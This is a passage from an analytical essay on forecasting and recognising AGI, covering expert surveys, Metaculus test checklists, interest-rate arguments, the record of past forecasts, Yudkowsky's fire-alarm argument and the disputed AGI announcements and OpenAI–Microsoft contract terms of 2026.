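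They also had to turn each person's three answers into a smooth curve and then average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps involve judgement calls. When Adamczewski weighted tasks and occupations equally, the median expert thought full automation 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. A single headline date leaves out how much the experts disagreed. The middle half of them gave probabilities for 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

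Forecasts are earlier when the target is easier. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The experts gave even odds that such machines would exist by 2040 to 2050.

### A panel with a strict definition

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of predicting things such as the outcomes of elections and wars. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

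The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. This requirement is demanding because a system that failed in just one such occupation would not count.

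The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Reports often leave out the assumption. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% to remove it gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

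The panellists were also predicting their colleagues' opinions, which could lag behind the technology. Critics complained that the institute had obscured this when it presented an earlier question, and the institute revised its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. One critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes a case where wording had a larger effect. In an earlier survey by the institute, people put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of unlikely events beside the question, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

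People who work at AI companies expect faster progress than most people do. In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff see unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take such jobs. A Nobel-level discovery would not meet the institute's definition of AGI. Croxton (2026) reported in November, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that some experts thought even superintelligent AI might arrive in 2027.

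### Turning AGI into a checklist

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of predictions in October 2026 with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction includes no definition of AGI, so there is no criterion for scoring it a year later.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, avoids this problem by replacing AGI with lists of tests. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires one system that can:

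- pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver award, a prize for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd schemas
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

A second question, about "general" AI, has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. It must average at least 90% on the MMLU exam, with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Both questions also require the system to be unified enough to discuss what it is doing, so a bundle of separate programs would not qualify.

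A checklist resolves only when a system passes the slowest item. If each of four items had an 80% chance of falling by some date, and the chances were independent, the chance that all four had fallen would be

$$0.8^4 \approx 41\%$$

The real chances are probably correlated, which would raise this figure, but one difficult item can still delay the date by years. A system that outperformed every office worker would fail the second list if no robot could assemble the model car. The opposite error is also possible, because Clerk, the imaginary system that does most jobs but can't learn a new card game, could pass the list if its training had covered model cars and it had a suitable robot body.

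Forecasts on both questions have moved much earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND, using language models to write the first draft. They report that forecasts moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for criteria that include robotics. Forecasts from surveys and computing models have also moved earlier, and the reviewers take the agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal. But the methods are not very independent, because the people who use them follow the same model releases and read one another's forecasts.

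### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money when they are wrong, unlike people who answer surveys. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. Their argument rests on a standard formula:

$$r = \rho + \delta + \theta g$$

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how strongly people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and δ is the yearly risk that everyone dies. g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

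If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 10%, the rate would rise to 11%, because people who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. A yearly extinction risk of 8% with growth still at 2% would have the same effect, because people who might not live to use their savings also have less reason to save. Chow and colleagues found that rates on loans of 30 years or more were far below such levels. They concluded that investors either did not expect transformative AI within that time or were badly mispricing these loans.

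One objection is that the formula treats everyone as a single average consumer. If a few owners expect to collect most of the gains while everyone else worries about losing a job, most people may save more, which pushes rates down. Another objection is that investors who expect AGI may be unable to correct rates that are too low. A bet on higher rates can lose money for years before it pays off, and investors who expect extinction have little reason to make that bet because they don't expect to live to spend the profits.

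Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Under the formula, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or disaster, the opposite of what they would have done if each release had convinced them that transformative AI was near. But saving out of fear could also explain the fall.

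Low rates are better evidence against explosive economic growth than against AGI. A system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but cost five times as much as a human worker might add little to growth at first. Sarma and colleagues count investment in AI as an informed bet on progress, but it is ambiguous evidence for AGI because a data centre can be profitable without it.

### How earlier forecasts have done

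In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Herbert Simon, for example, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Forecasters have said "about twenty years" so often that there is good reason to discount such figures. But a list of failed predictions doesn't show that forecasters are usually too optimistic, because until AGI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be proven wrong.

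Forecasts of smaller milestones can be too early or too late. In 2016 the researchers in the Grace survey expected AI to be able to win at the World Series of Poker in under four years, and the program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, which was too early. They did not expect AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, until about 2050, but in 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, when the best student had scored 90.

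Forecasters have done worst on mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. They most often named computing and mathematical work as the last job machines would take over. In the next survey, described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the expected date for solving such a problem moved to about 2054. The median expert in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. AI solved one of the Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026.

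Superforecasters have not done better than specialists on questions about AI progress. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the 2025 mathematics olympiad, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance do happen, but other forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

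*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario had its largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

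Todd says he had partly overlooked that steady progress can be hard to see when scores are low, as it was on the Remote Labor Index. An early rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a later one from 10% to 20%. He had also assumed that progress would slow towards its pre-2024 pace.

Company leaders were the main exception, and Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Famous predictions did worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five it had settled by September, one succeeded and four failed, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two records differ partly because the Ledger picks the most prominent predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a failure.

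A group that followed AI closely was more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly early-career and worried about AI risk.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineering (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
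| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

They were close on most benchmarks but expected only about half the actual revenue. A little of that error came from using a starting revenue figure that was several months old. They also expected far more public concern than there was. Todd likewise found that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. So almost everyone underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue, but not all of its effects.

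### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Nobody can yet score forecasters on AGI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, so their skill may not extend to an unprecedented event decades away.

The 421 forecasters provide a rough test of whether short-term accuracy is evidence for long-term forecasts. Half of them expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI found that this half had predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected such AI later. By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally likely on two views should not change anyone's confidence in either. The forecasters' good benchmark predictions therefore don't support the 2030 date, although the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress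 in 2026* raises the naive inference that they do.

People can agree about future test scores but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, are an example. Erdil expects AGI to take decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of how much progress is still needed.

Forecasters who have underestimated the speed of benchmark progress should still reconsider their AGI dates if those dates depend on the same expectations. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If METR's trend continues from about 5.4 hours in November 2026, AI would reach eight hours around January 2027, so a gain that the experts expected to take about four years may take eight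 months.

How far this should move their date of 2050 depends on how fast they think the remaining steps will go. AGI would arrive around 2030 if every remaining step also went six times faster than they expected, and in the mid-2040s if only this step went faster. The panel has changed its views slowly so far. On a ten-level scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

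### Sceptics with dates

Some sceptics have made predictions specific enough to check. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029. Marcus named five things that AI would be unable to do, and would lose if it managed three:

- follow a film and explain what is going on
- answer questions reliably about a novel's plot and characters
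- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus's prediction still looks safe on the cooking task, since robots remain far behind software. It looks much less safe on the coding and proof tasks, given how quickly AI has improved at both. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a prediction about AI's progress in mathematics that Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". Todd counts it among the few predictions that proved right. But even if Marcus lost the bet, the winning system might not be AGI by other definitions, because three of the five tasks concern only reading, coding and proofs.

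In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI about a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The 1% is hard to defend now, because the same group underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are easier to defend, because they allow for obstacles that no current test measures.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave more detailed reasons for doubt in 2025. He gave AI an even chance of learning on the job as easily as a person by about 2032, and no sooner, because models don't build up experience over months as an employee does. He also expected slow progress in operating computers, but it has been faster than he expected, as the OSWorld scores show. His first reason has weakened too, because models now keep notes between sessions and can learn an unfamiliar game within hours, but neither ability amounts to building expertise in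 a particular job over months.

Patel also observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. Epoch AI notes as a counterexample that revenue grew faster than even the optimists expected. Sceptics can reply that customers may pay a great deal for a tool that still needs supervision. Leading models have failed to meet the standard of an employee at Epoch AI, which supports the sceptics.

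In 2025 Chollet said he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, or around 2030, because models had begun to adapt to problems they had not seen before. He had earlier objected that models could only apply memorised patterns, but their later results on ARC-AGI-3 make that harder to defend. His objection that they need far more data than people do still holds.

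Short-range predictions can test a sceptic's reasons much sooner than a forecast date for AGI can. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) listed things that AI probably would not do by the end of the year. One prediction, made with 80% confidence, was that AI with only general-purpose software around the model would not play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and in June a newer Claude model finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. By August the author had conceded that the prediction seemed to have failed.

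## Whether AGI would be recognised only after it arrived

Anyone who predicts that AI will finish Pokémon can easily check whether it has. AGI may be harder to recognise, and some people think we will do so only in retrospect. That could mean any of three things:

- Before AGI arrives, no sign will prove that it is near.
- When AGI arrives, nobody will notice.
- When AGI arrives, people will notice the system but disagree about whether it is AGI.

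Each of these can be true without the others. Earthquakes give no conclusive warning, but everyone notices them. Hardly anyone notices when the last member of a species dies. Everyone in Italy knew about the sack of Rome, but historians still disagree about when the Roman Empire fell.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky made the best-known case that no sign will be conclusive in 2017. He began with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those sitting with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. In groups of three real participants, someone reported it in only three groups out of eight. If each of the three had been as likely to act as a lone student, someone would have done so in 98% of groups:

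$$1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%$$

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they act calm while watching how the others react, and everyone sees a room full of calm people. A fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge, meaning everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. But people can leave when they hear one without fear of looking foolish.

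By a fire alarm for AGI, Yudkowsky means an event that would make it common knowledge that AGI is near and that it is acceptable to act on this. He argues that there will never be one:

1. A technology arrives when the best-informed people can build it. Most experts know less than these people do, but they judge how far away the technology is by what they know themselves.
2. Not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.
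3. Tools improve quickly. In 2017, one student could do in a week almost anything that the whole field could do with neural networks in 2012, so the difficulty of a task with today's tools is a poor guide to when someone will manage it.
4. Whenever AI does something impressive, people can reasonably say that the task was easier than it looked.
5. So until AGI is actually running, respectable experts will be able to deny that it is near, and no event will create common knowledge that it is.

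Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI would definitely not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers: unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas. The Winograd prediction was correct, but models passed 90% about a year after the deadline. Yudkowsky argued that people who can't say what will be impossible in two years have no basis for ruling anything out over ten.

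This is a good objection to confident claims that AGI is far away. It is less clear that the uncertainty must last until AGI arrives, which Yudkowsky argued mainly from history.

### The Wright brothers and Fermi

According to Yudkowsky, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother Orville achieved it. The story comes from a speech Wilbur gave in France in 1908, though Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur made the remark after a discouraging summer with a glider that produced far less lift than published tables predicted. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and made better tables, and their 1902 glider flew well. They applied for a patent in March 1903, nine months before their first powered flight.

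Yudkowsky's other main example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who he says was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before overseeing the first one. The figure comes from the physicist Leo Szilard's recollection of a conversation early that year. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi doubted that splitting uranium atoms would release enough neutrons to split others. Within weeks, experiments at Columbia University showed that it released extra neutrons. In August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction might soon be possible. The first reactor worked in December 1942, nearly four years after the conversation.

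Both stories are broadly true, but in each case the best-informed people changed their minds after a decisive measurement, at least a year before they succeeded. The stories therefore don't show that experts remain equally uncertain until the end. They are better evidence that outsiders get no warning. In October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wrights flew, the *New York Times* guessed that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The American government kept its nuclear research secret, so most people learned about it from the bombing of Hiroshima.

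Yudkowsky also chose cases in which experts were wrong. By contrast, President Kennedy set the goal in 1961 of landing people on the Moon by the end of the decade, and NASA did so in 1969. Engineers knew how far away the Moon was and roughly what a rocket had to do to get there, but nobody has a comparable specification for AGI.

### A die that gives no warning

A simple game shows how an event can come without warning even to someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, and let E be the expected number of rolls. You always need one roll, and 19 times out of 20 it leaves you back where you started, so

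$$E = 1 + \frac{19}{20}E$$

which gives E = 20. This is true before the first roll, after a hundred failures and just before the roll that produces the 1. At that point you expect to need 20 more rolls and in fact need only one, but you have made no mistake.

If you roll a twenty-sided die until you have five 1s, the expected wait starts at 100 rolls and drops by 20 with each 1. Just before the last 1, it is still 20 rolls. If you don't know how many 1s you need, you can't tell how close you are after getting one. Yudkowsky sees AI in roughly this way, because he thinks that after each breakthrough we still won't know how many more we need.

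If you don't know how many sides the die has, each failure is evidence that it has more, and the expected wait grows. Under Laplace's rule, after n failures you need n + 1 further trials for an even chance of success. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a 50% chance of it arriving within the next 71 years. If those years passed without success, the rule would give a 50% chance within the next 142.

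Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' estimate of how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of AI that could do every task fell by 21 years. The estimate would have stayed the same if waiting for AGI were like waiting to roll a particular number on a 20-sided die. If progress had matched expectations, it would have fallen by only the seven years between the surveys. It fell further because the researchers kept learning that progress was faster than they had thought.

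People can measure the rate of AI progress, and forecasters predicted many of the 2025 benchmark scores fairly well, but they disagree about how much progress AGI would require. Particular abilities may also be hard to predict. For example, small networks of the same size either learned to add long numbers or didn't, depending on luck in training. If a definition of AGI requires such an ability, its arrival could still be a surprise.

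### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), who led the surveys of AI researchers, replied that Yudkowsky overestimates the importance of alarms, because people often ignore real ones. In a filmed version of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed put despite both the smoke and a ringing fire alarm. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store, all in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving. Much of this evidence consists of videos and social media posts, so it shows that people sometimes ignore alarms but not how often.

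Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people respond to danger too slowly, but doesn't think it stops them from responding. Evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people risk looking foolish, which makes it easier for others to follow. Grace argues that people have acted on other risks in this way without an alarm, and that alarms can be built, but takes no position on whether there will be one for AGI.

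The effort to protect the ozone layer is a good example of early action. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone. The United States banned most uses of them in spray cans in 1978. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and countries agreed on a global treaty in 1987. Gradual evidence was therefore enough for the first measures, although worldwide action may have needed a dramatic discovery.

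Something similar may be happening with AI. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Pachocki expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. His warning did not depend on agreement that AGI was near or already here.

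OpenAI's safety framework also includes something like an alarm for particular dangers. A model reaches its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step help. When OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra might reach this threshold, it slowed the release to do more safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The threshold was useful because OpenAI had decided in advance what to look for. But OpenAI also judged whether its own model had reached it, and an alarm for AGI would need agreement on a much vaguer ability.

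### Why recognition may come late

General intelligence is vague, like baldness. A man who gradually loses his hair goes bald, but not on any particular day. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that general intelligence is better thought of as a scorecard with many dimensions than as something a system either has or lacks.

Philosophers disagree about such cases. Timothy Williamson thinks that there is an exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, but that nobody can know what it is. Supervaluationists think that a vague statement is true if it would be true wherever one could reasonably draw the line, false if it would be false wherever one could reasonably draw it, and otherwise neither. On their view, "AGI has arrived" becomes true only when a system satisfies every reasonable definition. If AI satisfies the easiest definition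 several years before the hardest, people who know all the facts can disagree throughout that period. Vagueness therefore makes late agreement likely, and even people who eventually agree that AGI exists may never agree on when it arrived.

Defining AGI by its economic impact delays recognition in a different way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that it wouldn't be obvious when someone had built AGI. No level of ability leads to sudden effects, they say, since businesses and institutions take a long time to adopt a technology. For example, Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not provide half of the power in American factories until around 1920.

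A definition that depends on such effects can't be checked until the data come in, which may take a very long time if the effects are modest. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, a survey that the economist Basil Halperin helped to run found that most people expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. Suppose that growth typically varies by two points from year to year around a known average. Over n years, the average then varies by about 2/√n through chance alone, and a change has to be about twice that size to stand out. For half a point, this means

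$$2 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.5$$

so n is 64 years. An increase of eight points would stand out in the first year. Late recognition is therefore likely only if the effect on growth is small, and in that case people may reasonably doubt that the system meets a definition based on large effects. OpenAI's charter avoids some of this delay, because it asks whether systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which evaluators could test before employers adopt them.

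Outsiders may also learn of a system's abilities late because its developers have not released it. Greg Brockman says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022. OpenAI released it the following March. He recalls that its importance was obvious from the first conversation, though he was speaking four years later. OpenAI was worse at predicting the public's reaction to GPT-3.5, the weaker model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It had been paying about 200 people to test the product and did not expect it to become so popular.

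Even developers can miss abilities that users draw out after release. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, which raised an OpenAI model's score on one set from 18% to 79%. Brockman says that letting models write notes to themselves has also worked far better than expected, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness. A model could therefore be able to meet a definition of AGI before anyone runs it with the right instructions and software. Because so many people experiment with each new model, this seems more likely to delay recognition by months than by decades.

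### Early claims that AGI had arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the leading models of 2023 already had the most important parts of AGI. Unlike earlier systems, which did tasks their engineers had chosen in advance, these models could discuss almost any topic, work in dozens of languages and attempt tasks nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggested four reasons why people were reluctant to call this AGI: distrust of the available tests, loyalty to other theories of intelligence, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences.

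About a week later, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) rejected the claim. There was a good reason to be reluctant to accept it that had little to do with loyalty or worry. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the models invented sources and made simple mistakes in arithmetic, but they didn't think AGI had to be reliable. The DeepMind levels classed ChatGPT as general but only "Emerging", so someone could accept everything Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said about its abilities and still deny that it was human-level AGI.

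They predicted that people would recognise these models as the first AGI decades later, just as people now recognise ENIAC, completed in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. But the US War Department presented ENIAC to the press as a general-purpose electronic computer in February 1946, so recognition took months. A better example of late recognition is Colossus, a British codebreaking computer from 1944 that the government kept secret until the 1970s.

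In 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI had reached human-level general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they relied on tiers of evidence instead of a single decisive test, and held that AI had met the first two. The first tier covers abilities like ordinary conversation and schoolwork, the second expert performance in several fields, and the third superhuman performance.

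Tiers suit a vague concept because each one adds evidence without having to settle the question alone. But they mostly describe how well a system performs. A critic could accept that AI has expert skill in many fields and still object that it can't, for example, learn a job over several months as an ordinary employee can.

These claims are evidence against the idea that nobody will notice AGI when it arrives. If the models of 2023 were AGI, at least two prominent researchers noticed within a year of ChatGPT's release. If they weren't, people can announce AGI too early as well as too late.

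### The announcements of September 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, Brockman ended his briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reports that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In the Stratechery interview before the launch, he said the system to cross most people's threshold might be the previous model, Astra or the next one. He said OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would agree on, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

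Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. He had already said in March that AGI existed. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman had then asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, which is a narrow and unusual test. Huang did not define AGI in his September statement.

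Huang's opinion is weak evidence because his company benefits if people believe it. Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The Next Web points out that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. In its official announcements, OpenAI emphasised benchmark scores and did not use the term "AGI".

Several experts disagreed with Huang. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that there was not yet enough evidence, even though Astra had just scored almost perfectly on his organisation's test. Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had got GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but had to supervise it for three hours. His complaint about GPT-5.6 is reasonable, but it doesn't show what Astra can do.

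Marcus said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He referred to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed in 2024. Success at eight or more would count as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had also helped to develop the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. The criticism is fair for the screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could write, but not for the film task. Marcus also can't have invented the list in response to Astra, because he published it almost two years earlier.

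The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference on AGI, compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. They include the Turing test and several others:

- The Coffee Test, suggested by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee.
- The Robot Student Test requires it to enrol at a university and earn a degree.
- The Employment Test, from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, requires it to do the jobs that people do for a living.
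- The Lovelace Test requires it to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it.

The AGI Society concluded that no test is generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed abilities. The available scores were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on one of automating work. The tests also differ in what they require. A system without a body fails the Coffee Test however well it reasons, while the DeepMind levels leave out physical tasks.

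The comparison also raised the problem of which system people were judging. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra only helped to formalise and check the proof. The AGI Society rightly warns against combining the abilities of different systems, since most definitions treat AGI as a single system. But the proof supports Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed people, because the public was debating whether Astra was AGI while OpenAI had a more capable model.

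The market reaction was also inconclusive. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell by 2% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15%. Halperin thinks share prices reflect too many other things, such as competition between AI companies, and prefers real interest rates as a guide. These had risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release hardly affected them.

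The claim that people will notice AGI but disagree about it fits the events of September much better than the claim that nobody will notice. Many people doubted reports of the Wright brothers' first flights for years, but Wilbur's public flights in France in August 1908 ended the doubts within days, because everyone agreed on what flying was. Anyone with a subscription could soon try Astra, but this couldn't end the dispute in the same way, because people wanted different things from AGI.

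### When a contract depended on the answer

For several years, the date of AGI's arrival also had financial consequences. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to its technology, excluding AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms from then on.

| Date | How the companies would identify AGI | What depended on it |
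|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter defined it, and OpenAI could decide alone | Microsoft's rights to new technology |
| 2023 | Reportedly, a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's rights to new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an independent expert panel would verify it | Revenue payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to research methods |
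| April 2026 | No test | Nothing |

The early terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI as soon as possible. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so prematurely. The profit figure was at least measurable, but it had little to do with general intelligence, since a narrow system could earn $100 billion and a generally intelligent one could lose money to cheaper rivals.

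OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28 that an expert panel would verify AGI. OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if they were AGI, so less depended on the panel's decision than before. With the panel, neither company would decide a question in which it had a stake. The announcement did not say who the experts would be or what test they would use, although any choice of test would have favoured one company over the other.

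The arrangement lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies. This seems right, because the payments and the licence now end on fixed dates.

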